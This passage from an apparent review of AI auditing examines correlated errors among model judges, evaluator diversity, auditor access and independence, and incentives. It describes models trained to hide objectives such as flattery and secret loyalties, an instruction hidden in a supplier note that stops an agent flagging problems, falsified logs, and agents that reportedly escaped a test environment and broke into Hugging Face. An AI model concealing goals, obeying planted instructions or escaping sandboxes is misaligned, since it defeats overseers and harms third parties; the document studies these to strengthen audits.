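The experiments disagree about whether judges from different families make more independent errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and each of the three most correlated pairs had models from two different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, family and prompt style did not generally explain the shared errors, though family mattered on one set of preferences. A panel with a low effective number of independent judges can still be useful. The 21 judges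 in *SynthAVE* did better together than any of them alone.

#### Judges that use different criteria

Evaluators that work in different ways can miss very different failures. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses to an automated attack. One evaluator searched for typical refusal phrases, three were safety classifiers and four were prompts for GPT-4o. A human annotator judged 48 of the responses to be successful attacks.

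All eight evaluators flagged 10 responses, none flagged 918, and they disagreed about the other 112. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successes, including 23 responses to requests for misinformation, which it has no category for. The classifier Llama Guard 3 missed only three, so all eight evaluators together missed at most three. An auditor who read the 122 responses flagged by at least one evaluator would catch at least 45 of the 48 successes.

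This is a much better result for a search than Kohli's, where all nine judges got the same 51 items wrong, but the two tasks are hard to compare. Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm, and the only human annotator was one of the researchers. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a point of reference rather than the truth.

### Hard questions or shared habits

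Two models may be wrong together because a question is hard for everyone, or because they share a tendency that other models lack. The difference matters to an auditor because replacing a model can remove only the shared tendency. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to difficulty. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much humans disagree, and a question that people find easy may be hard for language models.

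Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimated question difficulty from the language models' own answers. They reanalysed the data of Kim and colleagues, with whom they share a co-author, using a standard model from educational testing. This model gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and treats answers as independent once both are known. Most of the unexplained correlation between language models then shrank sharply, and some became negative.

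This result doesn't prove that the models have few habits in common, because if they all share a habit, the questions on which it misleads them look like hard questions. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, these seemed hardly correlated, and the correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models. They also prove that any pattern of joint errors can be described as independent errors, given enough hidden properties of the questions. We therefore can't tell from the answers alone how much is due to difficulty and how much to shared habits, but the panel misses the same items in either case.

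#### Copies of one model

Comparing copies of one model with teams of different models gives more direct evidence. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) makes this comparison using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. In the paper's version, each player interpreted hints by one of two hidden conventions. Language models acted as observers, reading the first two rounds of 250 games and inferring each player's convention. The table shows how often a single observer got a player's convention wrong, and how often all three observers in a team did, counting only players for whom they had some evidence.

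| Observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Equivalent number of independent observers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini, three copies | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three copies | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three copies | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three copies | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
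| Claude Opus 5.5, three copies | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The last column gives the number of independent observers, each as accurate as these, who would all be wrong together as often as these are. This makes it a suitable measure for a search. It differs from the effective number used for averages.

The better models make fewer mistakes, but their copies share a larger fraction of them. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, three others did too 41% of the time. For Opus 5.5, the figure was 78%. Extra copies remove the errors a model makes by chance, and the best model makes few of those. Letting Opus 5.5 reason with 13 times as many tokens didn't help. Three copies were then equivalent to 1.10 independent observers.

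Beaumaster and Schrater attribute most of the shared error to difficulty, but three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong together 1.66 times as often as difficulty and accuracy alone would predict. The two weakest models showed no such excess, and mixing different models removed it. The mixed Claude team failed together less often than three copies of Opus 5.5, even though its members were less accurate on average.

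The estimate of difficulty is based on only five models, four of them from Anthropic. If Jo and colleagues' argument is right, a habit shared by all Claude models could be mistaken for difficulty here. The experiment provides stronger evidence that using a different model helped than it does about why the remaining errors were shared.

People share errors as well. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people labelling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For people judging emotions in video clips and for forecasters, the factor was 2.7. Forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But pairs of forecasters on the same team, who saw one another's forecasts, were both wrong 15% more often than pairs from different teams. The teams may not have been assigned at random,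 but the result is a reason to have evaluators report their findings before they talk to one another.

#### Choosing models that differ

An auditor could assemble a better panel by predicting which models fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether the way models write can predict this. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together.

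If the responses compress to C(x) and C(y) bytes separately and to C(xy) together, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, responses that compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,700 together have a distance of (1,700 − 1,000)/1,200, or about 0.58. If the second response added nothing new, the distance would be close to zero. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the characters within each response and measured the distances again. They removed the part of the original distances that the scrambled distances could predict, to separate similarity in the order of the characters from similarity in which characters the responses used.

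All 38 models also answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. The researchers measured how much more often two models gave the same wrong answer than chance would produce, taking into account which wrong answers the other models tended to give. Among the 703 pairs, models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the separate intervals excluded zero on only four.

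The joint-error score fell by about half, from 0.167 to 0.086, between the most similar and the most different pairs. Differences in the meaning of the responses had almost no effect on that score. Reading two models' answers may therefore be a misleading way to judge whether the models are diverse.

A correlation of −0.22 explains only about 5% of the variation in ranks, so the method is a weak guide to any particular pair. Tieman and Markou compared existing models and did not test whether a panel chosen this way does better. Their measure also combines how often both models are wrong with how often their wrong answers match.

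#### Why the company matters so little

Models from different companies get the same hard questions, just as the 27 student programs got the same awkward inputs. The models may also have learned similar things. Kim and colleagues cite studies that found that different models represent text in similar ways internally, and suggest this as a possible mechanism. Companies probably train on much of the same public text, but none of these experiments changed the training data to test whether that is the cause.

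The wording of the task can also lead evaluators to make the same error. In the Hanabi experiment, Beaumaster and Schrater found that when a player had received no hint, most answers named the convention that the prompt listed first. When they swapped the definitions of the two conventions, the preference mostly followed the label rather than the definition. Giving the same prompt to models from several companies would not remove this source of error.

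Improvement itself may also make models' errors more similar. As models become more accurate, they stop making individual mistakes on easy questions, and their remaining errors are on questions that all models find hard. This would explain why Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, and Beaumaster and Schrater all found more similar errors among better models, but not the additional excess similarity among copies of Opus 5.5.

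### Searching for hidden behaviours

The experiments so far gave every evaluator the same items to judge. When evaluators search for failures, they also choose where to look, so they can miss a failure by never producing evidence of it. Researchers at Anthropic have studied this with models they trained to misbehave.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a model with a hidden objective. Human teams had audited the same model in an earlier exercise. A single investigation identified the cause of the model's behaviour 13% of the time. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

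If each investigation independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time. The pooled agent used many investigations and did no better, at 42%. But it had to settle on an answer and could have failed to recognise a correct report, so the 42% reflects both searching and judging. The exercise also involved a single hidden objective, so it can't show how the investigations' misses would vary from one failure to another.

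*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a later and more varied set of test models. It contains 56 versions of a Llama model, which combine 14 hidden behaviours with four training methods. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties, and the researchers trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each run it could submit up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

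With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. This average doesn't show how much repeated runs would help. If every model had a 37% chance of being exposed in each run, five runs would expose about 90% of them. If the agent exposed the same 37% of models every time, five runs would still expose only 37%. The results are somewhere in between, since the agent found flattery very reliably but often failed to provoke the subtler behaviours.

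The best tools raised the average success rate above 50%, and some exposed behaviours that the agent otherwise missed every time. One model praised its user's work excessively only if the user appeared to work at Anthropic. The tool that exposed this had the model write messages that its users might send. The model wrote messages from Anthropic researchers, and the agent found the trigger by sending them back. Another tool, which interpreted the model's internal activity, raised the agent's success rate at finding opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%.

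An agent with a 17% chance of success per run would fail sixteen times in a row in 5% of cases, so sixteen failures don't prove that a behaviour is invisible without the tool. But the 88% result shows that changing the tool was clearly better than repeating the search.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that better evidence didn't always lead to a discovery. Some tools reliably produced revealing output, but the agent used them only five to ten times, followed false leads or failed to recognise what it had seen. In such cases, another reader of the same output might help, but running the tool again would not.

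### New participants and new instructions

Evidence about human searchers comes mainly from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), by Thomas Maillart, Mingyi Zhao, Jens Grossklags and John Chuang, studied 35 public programmes and found that a researcher's chance of discovering another bug in the same programme falls quickly, and that higher rewards can hardly make up for this. Companies therefore gain more by attracting new researchers than by keeping the same ones. Researchers also have good reason to move to newly opened programmes, where easy bugs remain.

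This pattern fits the idea that each person has a limited set of methods and soon exhausts it. It doesn't show how independent the researchers' misses are, because nobody knows the full set of bugs. Bounties typically pay only the first person to report a bug, so the number of successful reports also leaves out much of the overlap between researchers' findings, which an auditor would need for a capture-recapture estimate. Researchers also weren't assigned to programmes at random, and those who join may be particularly suited to the software.

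New evaluators may still search the same areas if they receive the same instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from an open request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories.

They then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attempts in total. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those that explicitly defined harm led to fewer. The results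 were similar when a leading model was both attacker and target.

These differences in success rates don't show whether two sets of instructions lead to the same failures or different ones. The researchers conclude more broadly that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. If ten teams receive a brief about physical harm, they may all miss a failure that causes only psychological harm, however different the teams are.

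### Known failures and failures nobody has found

The experiments compare evaluators with very different reference points, which limits what an auditor can infer from each.

| Study | Task | Reference point | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight and Leveson | Computing answers | Reference program | Joint failures |
| Kim and colleagues | Answering questions, judging | Answer key | Matching answers when both models are wrong |
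| Goel and colleagues | Judging | Answer key | Similarity, and bias towards similar models |
| Kohli | Judging | Majority of 100 people | Joint errors |
| Wan and colleagues | Judging | One annotator | Misses and disagreement |
| Beaumaster and Schrater | Inferring a hidden convention | True convention | Joint errors |
| Tieman and Markou | Answering questions | Answer key | Matching wrong answers beyond chance |
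| Bricken and colleagues | Finding | Implanted objective | Success of single and pooled searches |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Finding | Implanted behaviours | Average success per run |
| Maillart and colleagues | Finding | None | New bugs reported |
| Feffer and colleagues | Finding | AI judge | Success of attacks |

Most of the evidence on how often evaluators make the same errors comes from tasks where they all judge the same item or answer the same question. The two experiments in which evaluators searched for known failures report success rates, but not how often different evaluators missed the same failure. An auditor who applies Kohli's correlation of 0.39 to a group of red teams is therefore guessing. The true figure could be lower, since the teams look in different places, or higher, if they all follow the same brief.

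*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) used an answer key to compare 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and every model was wrong on 160 of them. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers without the key would not have revealed the error.

Implanted behaviours let researchers check what a search has missed but, like the planted software faults, they include only what somebody has thought of. A panel may therefore find a smaller share of accidental failures than of implanted behaviours. It may also find a larger share, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to conceal what they do, and most models with accidental failures have had no such training. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

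An auditor could use earlier evaluators' records to count how many of them missed each failure discovered after a system's release. None of the experiments described here does this, and the count would cover only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

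## Choosing between another evaluator, a different one and more access

Suppose an auditor can add only one thing to an audit. The auditor could add another evaluator like the current ones, add one who uses different methods, or give the current evaluators more access, for instance to internal records or to a version of the system without its safeguards.

The best choice depends partly on how many evaluators the auditor already has. In the earlier system, 20% of failures are invisible to one kind of evaluator, and each evaluator of that kind misses 12.5% of the rest. Suppose that a different, less skilled evaluator misses half of all failures, independently of what the others miss, and that better access would make half of the invisible failures as easy to find as the visible ones. The table shows the share of failures that would still go undetected.

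| Addition | One evaluator at first | Five similar evaluators at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| A similar evaluator | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| A different evaluator | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| More access for everyone | 21.3% | 10.0% |

An auditor with one evaluator gains exactly as much from the access as from a second evaluator of the same kind. With five evaluators, a sixth adds practically nothing, while the access halves the number of missed failures. This comparison assumes that access costs the same however many evaluators use it. If the developer has to supervise each evaluator separately, access for five may cost five times as much as access for one.

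A sixth similar evaluator helps more if difficulty varies continuously and no failure is completely invisible. In the earlier system with Beta-distributed difficulty, it lowers the share of missed failures from 13.4% to 12.2%, while the different evaluator would lower it to 6.7%.

The auditor can use Chang and Zhang's limit to estimate from existing records how much another similar evaluator could add. The auditor can't use those records to estimate what a new method or a new kind of access would add, so these have to be tested, for example on planted failures.

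### When a weaker evaluator is the better addition

If evaluators A and B miss failures with probabilities p_A and p_B, and their misses have correlation c, then

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + c √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Suppose evaluator A misses 30% of failures. Adding a second evaluator who also misses 30%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.583 with A's, leaves 21.3% of failures undiscovered. Adding one who misses 50%, but with a correlation of only 0.2, leaves 19.6%. If the correlation were zero, this evaluator could miss up to 71% of failures and still be the better addition. An auditor who hires the candidate with the best individual score may therefore choose the wrong person. A more useful score would measure how many of the failures A missed each candidate can find.

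A redundant checker can even do harm if it also raises false alarms. Suppose a first check lets through 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are harmful. A second check misses the same 10 and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. The harmful share of what gets through rises from 1.00% to about 1.05%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a similar general result for any second check that repeats the first one's misses and wrongly blocks any harmless outputs.

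### Three kinds of independence

In that paper, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three kinds of independence.

Principal independence concerns who controls the auditor. A company reviewing its own work scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, an outside firm that the company pays scores 2, and an auditor that a third party appoints and pays scores 3.

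Substrate independence depends on which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system. An auditing agent that runs on the same model with the same tools gets 0. One that uses another company's model and other tools gets 2. To get a 3, the auditor and the system must share no trained component and obtain their data by separate routes. If either side won't disclose its components, the grade can't exceed 1.

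The evidence independence score depends on who could have altered the records without the auditor noticing. The agent's own account scores 0, and logs that its provider controls score 1. Records score 2 if an outsider has witnessed them, so that later changes would be detectable. A score of 3 requires secure hardware that also prevents the provider from inventing records.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that anyone who wants an undeserved favourable report needs to defeat only the weakest protection. An auditor who runs the company's own model on the company's own account of events therefore gets 0 overall, even if a regulator appointed them.

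#### The external firm with the same model

To compare audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled an agent that checks a company's purchases. The model covers four kinds of fault, including an instruction hidden in a supplier's note that stops the agent from flagging a problem, and an operator altering the agent's log afterwards. For each audit, they calculated the share of the agent's missed faults that the auditor would catch and report. The last column below gives this share for the kind of fault on which each audit does worst.

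| Audit | Principal | Substrate | Evidence | Caught and reported, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed records | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, secure records | 1 | 3 | 3 | 51.6% |
| External firm, different technology, secure records | 2 | 3 | 3 | 77.3% |
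| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, secure records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

The external firm would report 90% of what it catches, but its auditing agent catches only 9.9% of what the audited agent missed. The internal team with different technology would report only 60% of what it catches, but it catches 85.9% of what was missed. In this model, the internal team would therefore report almost six times as much of what the audited agent missed as the external firm would.

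Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated all these numbers from values they assumed, not from measurements of real audits. For example, they assumed that an auditor from the same model family shares the cause of 90% of its misses with the audited agent. The internal team's 51.6% depends on a very favourable assumption about the different technology. Under a more cautious assumption it falls to 30.6%, but the ranking stays the same. The two zeros don't depend on these values, because two of the four faults leave no trace in logs that the provider can rewrite.

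The same model implies that adding similar auditors eventually stops helping much. Suppose the audited agent and each auditor miss 10% of faults. Even an unlimited panel of auditors at substrate grade 0 would leave 9.0% of faults undetected. The figure is 7.0% at grade 1, 4.6% at grade 2 and 0.5% at grade 3. A single auditor at grade 2 leaves 4.9%, so it does better than an unlimited panel at grade 0 or 1.

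These levels are upper limits on the common-cause floor. The 4.6%, for example, comes from Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent ones, and the same figures are consistent with there being no floor. In that case, a large enough panel of similar auditors would outperform the single different one.

#### Limits of the weakest-link rule

Taking the lowest grade is cautious, but it discards information that an auditor with a fixed budget needs. The internal team with different technology and the regulator's auditor with the provider's logs both get a 1, but in the worst case the first catches 51.6% and the second catches nothing. An audit that gets a 2 in every respect catches 45.8%, which is less than the internal team catches.

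Taking the minimum grade is mainly an improvement over averaging. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the two across all 64 combinations of grades. On a common scale, the average overstated the worst-case result in 92% of combinations, and the minimum did so in 27%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 16% but understated it more often. They recommend publishing all three grades and treating the minimum as a summary.

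The calculations suggest spending an auditor's budget on whatever currently prevents detection. If the records can't show a fault, neither a better-motivated auditor nor different technology will find it in them. Once the records are sound, using different technology improves detection more in this model than changing who pays the auditor. The model leaves out false alarms and anything human auditors find for themselves, so it doesn't show whether an audit firm's own staff would justify their cost.

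### What access can do that numbers cannot

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 test of whether auditors could find an objective that Anthropic's researchers had hidden in a model. Anthropic ran this test before its work with automated auditing agents.

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers roughly as human raters would. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, which indicated that it had a general goal of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this goal.

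Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth team did not find it. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, that team had only API access, meaning it could send inputs and read outputs. On the fastest team, one researcher found the crucial training data in 90 minutes.

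The result is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only API access. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. Because only one team was limited to API access, the exercise also can't show how many such teams would match one with full access.

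It is also unclear which part of the access mattered. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that picks out concepts in a model's internal activity, which led it to documents about the invented errors. Anthropic's researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data for discussions of AI misbehaviour led to the documents just as well. They regard access to the data as crucial, but real models may not have a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with them. The autoencoder worked better when the researchers started from a symptom. When they searched the data for the model's odd omelette recipe, they found only other recipes, while the autoencoder pointed to the reward model's supposed errors.

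#### An exchange rate between access and queries

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, varying the number of queries, the computing power and the level of access to measure how well each can replace the others. Adding evaluators with the same access mainly adds queries, so the results suggest when a larger panel can make up for limited access.

In the first task, the networks estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest networks, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mostly needs more outputs, which extra evaluators could supply.

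In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the chance that a network rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the networks saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, success stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Showing them the model's raw score raised it by 0.08, adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05. Adding more evaluators who could see only the predictions would not have solved this problem, because they would all have missed the same manipulation.

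The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. The table shows average success on the same scale.

| Access | 100 labelled replies | 3,000 labelled replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None to the model's internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Seeing one internal layer helped slightly more than having 30 times as many replies. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor could ask for one layer and spend the rest of the budget on something else. This trade-off differs between models, though. For Mistral's model, more replies could make up for missing internal access.

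These networks had learned from examples of the lies they were looking for. An auditor who doesn't know how a system fails has no such examples. On new kinds of lies, the networks' average success fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one new kind, two of the models gave results no better than guessing. More training data often made performance on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the networks learned the peculiarities of the familiar lies. Access therefore helped most with failures that somebody had already described.

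Goyal and colleagues point out that other methods might do better with the same resources. The first two tasks also used very small models, and all three were simulations. The results show that the exchange rate depends on the task, but an auditor couldn't use the figures to set a budget.

#### Records that are genuine but incomplete

Access to records helps only if the records cover what the auditor needs. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that applied their grades to its own archive of web pages. In 74 cases, the archive's software had stopped reading at its size limit. Such a record can be genuine and still omit the end of the page. Of 298 pages whose content had changed, 294 kept the same length, so a tool that compared only lengths would have missed almost every change.

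Five evaluators who receive the same truncated log will all lack the same information, even if they come from different firms and use different methods. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend labelling each important record to show whether the reading finished, what it covers and what it leaves out. An auditor can then tell whether to hire another evaluator or obtain the missing part of the record.

### Working apart and sharing findings

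Evaluators who already have different information can also give one another access by sharing what they find. Sharing too early may make their errors more alike, as it seemed to do among forecasters. It also makes the overlap between their lists useless for estimating how many failures they missed, since a failure may be on two lists only because one evaluator told the other.

But evaluators who never talk may each hold half of a discovery. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions only if a request is both in the past tense and in Spanish. Each half of the trick produces a slightly odd answer, which an evaluator notices 30% of the time, independently for each half. A single evaluator notices both with probability 9%. If five work separately and never compare notes, the chance that at least one of them has both halves is 37.6%. If they pool their notes at the end, they need only have both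 halves between them, and the chance is

(1 − 0.7^5)² ≈ 69.2%

If the evaluators instead talk from the start and follow the same leads, so that they notice or miss each half together, the chance falls back to 9%. The benefit comes from searching separately first and combining the results later.

An audit could have two stages. In the first, each evaluator works alone and submits a dated list of failures, oddities and areas searched. The auditor matches the failures across lists and uses the overlap to estimate how many remain undiscovered. In the second stage, everyone sees all the lists, and the auditor spends the remaining budget on combining clues and dividing up unsearched areas. The auditor sends second-stage findings to the developer for repair but leaves them out of the overlap estimate.

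The auditor should decide in advance when the first stage ends, or a striking early discovery will tempt everyone to pursue it. The auditor should still report a dangerous failure to the developer immediately, but can do so without telling the other evaluators, who continue to test an unrepaired copy. If they tested the repaired system, they could no longer find that failure, and the overlap between the evaluators' findings would be too small.

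Safeguard testing can use both approaches. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its protections keep the risk of misuse low. In this plan, the developer records separately how many harmful requests each red teamer gets the model to fulfil, and how long this takes. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can make several variations of a successful one and give them to different red teamers, to test how quickly it can repair such weaknesses. The second exercise needs shared findings because it tests the repairs rather than estimating the number of weaknesses.

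### Whether evaluators have reason to look hard

The calculations so far assume that additional evaluators try equally hard and that all their results count. If a developer can choose which result to publish, having more evaluators to choose from can make an audit less reliable. Suppose an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing any one audit, independently of the others. If it must pass five audits, its chance of doing so is 0.24%. If the developer can commission five audits and publish only the most favourable, the chance of a clean report is 83%.

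Evaluators who depend on developers for work may notice this and become more lenient. Competition would then favour the firms least likely to find anything. This reasoning identifies an incentive but doesn't establish how often AI companies or their auditors act on it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The contract terms would remove the 83% problem only if they required companies to disclose every audit they commission, at least to a regulator.

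#### Paying for vigilance

Bova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors for each violation they catch can discourage good auditing. In their model, auditors choose whether to invest in effective methods, and companies see that choice before deciding how safely to behave. A company facing a good auditor behaves safely, so the auditor catches nothing and earns no reward.

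Bova and colleagues instead propose paying every auditor and taking the money back if the government discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. They call this scheme vigilant incentives. In their main example, good auditing costs 1 unit more than poor auditing, the payment is 1.2 units and a poor auditor detects nothing. When companies behave safely only if they face a good auditor, the auditors' profits are as follows.

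| | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid per violation caught | −1 | 0 |
| Paid unless a missed violation comes to light | 0.2 | 0 |

The second scheme makes good auditing worthwhile. In simulations where auditors and companies imitate successful competitors, many, but not all, auditors then invest in good methods. Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to about 10 makes no difference. But the model assigns auditors to companies, so it doesn't test whether companies would shop for lenient auditors.

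The scheme requires the government to find out what the auditors missed, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only a share s of the violations that a poor auditor missed, that auditor would keep 1.2 × (1 − s) on average, and auditors would earn more by auditing well only if s were above 83%. At s = 50%, the payment would have to exceed 2 units. No payment of this kind would make auditors look harder for a failure that neither they nor the government can detect.

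Bova and colleagues themselves also warn that rewarding auditors can cause overregulation. If the risk is low and safety work slows a company down considerably, the rewards can make companies safer than would be best for society. A government that doesn't yet know how dangerous a technology is will struggle to set the payment. Bova and colleagues also found that adding a reward for each catch to the vigilant scheme weakened it.

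Their argument concerns a company's conduct, which the company can change when a strict auditor arrives. A weakness in a finished model remains no matter who looks for it, so paying for discoveries makes more sense in red teaming. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting past safeguards, and paying outside participants in a bug bounty only when they succeed. Red teamers should not own shares in the developer, because they would profit from a release that their findings might delay.

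Clymer and colleagues also suggest dropping contractors who perform much worse than the rest, to keep everyone motivated. This could remove someone the panel needs, because a red teamer who finds two failures that nobody else can find contributes more than one who finds twenty that everyone else also finds. An auditor could avoid this by deciding whom to drop by how many findings would be lost without each person.

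### What audits provide in 2025 and 2026

Clymer and colleagues wrote their plan with several staff of the UK AI Security Institute and drew much of its red-teaming advice from the institute's published principles. They recommend a diverse red team, so that it explores a wide enough range of ways around the safeguards. They also say its members should have at least the information and resources that an attacker would have, including cash and any jailbreaks for sale online. The plan doesn't treat a larger red team as a substitute for diversity or access.

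Brundage and colleagues make access central to their proposed AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Typical duration | Main access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of the system, some internal information |
| 2 | Months or more | Some internal access, samples of training data, incident records, staff interviews |
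| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any area of concern |
| 4 | Continuous | Enough to detect deliberate deception by the company |

In January 2026, they described level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A level 1 audit gives roughly the kind of access the unsuccessful team had in Anthropic's exercise. Auditors see training data only from level 2 up, and hiring more auditors would not raise an audit to that level.

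Brundage and colleagues also warn against examining only a company's best-known product. A developer may have other versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public system. If ten red teams are all given only the best-known product, they will miss a dangerous fault in an internal tool. An auditor could then learn more from a list of the company's other systems than from an eleventh team.

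Official rules often specify only who the evaluators should be. UK government guidance published in September 2026 tells public bodies to have AI systems tested by people outside the project team. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it doesn't specify how independent they must be, so a body could follow it with testers who use the audited system's own model family. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software likewise defines an independent auditor only by their relationship with the company.

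#### A few insiders or many outsiders

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding evaluators inside their companies, a step toward more access. Anthropic has since announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to do this. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have a lot of access, with many outside auditors, who are more independent but see less.

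Their experiments suggest that outsiders can measure something like a fairness gap well if they can send enough queries, but that an auditor needs to see inside the system to discover whether a developer has manipulated its answers. Working inside the company doesn't by itself improve an evaluator's substrate or evidence score on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales. An embedded evaluator who relies on the company's own models and editable logs would score 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence.

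Evaluators' access can be tightly restricted even on a company's premises. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after they had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Three more researchers might have read more records in that time, but they could not have queried the model either.

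#### Shared suppliers

Developers that hire different auditors may still depend on the same supplier. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. If several companies and their auditors used such a package, they would have to check which rules were running to find the problem, because the supplier's name and version would not reveal it.

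If two companies use a test environment built by the same contractor, a mistake in its configuration can affect both companies' audits. This wouldn't show that the auditors had missed any particular failure, but an auditor shouldn't count the two audits as separate evidence that the environment works. Before paying for another evaluator, it is therefore worth asking which models, tools, data and contractors that evaluator would share with the current ones.
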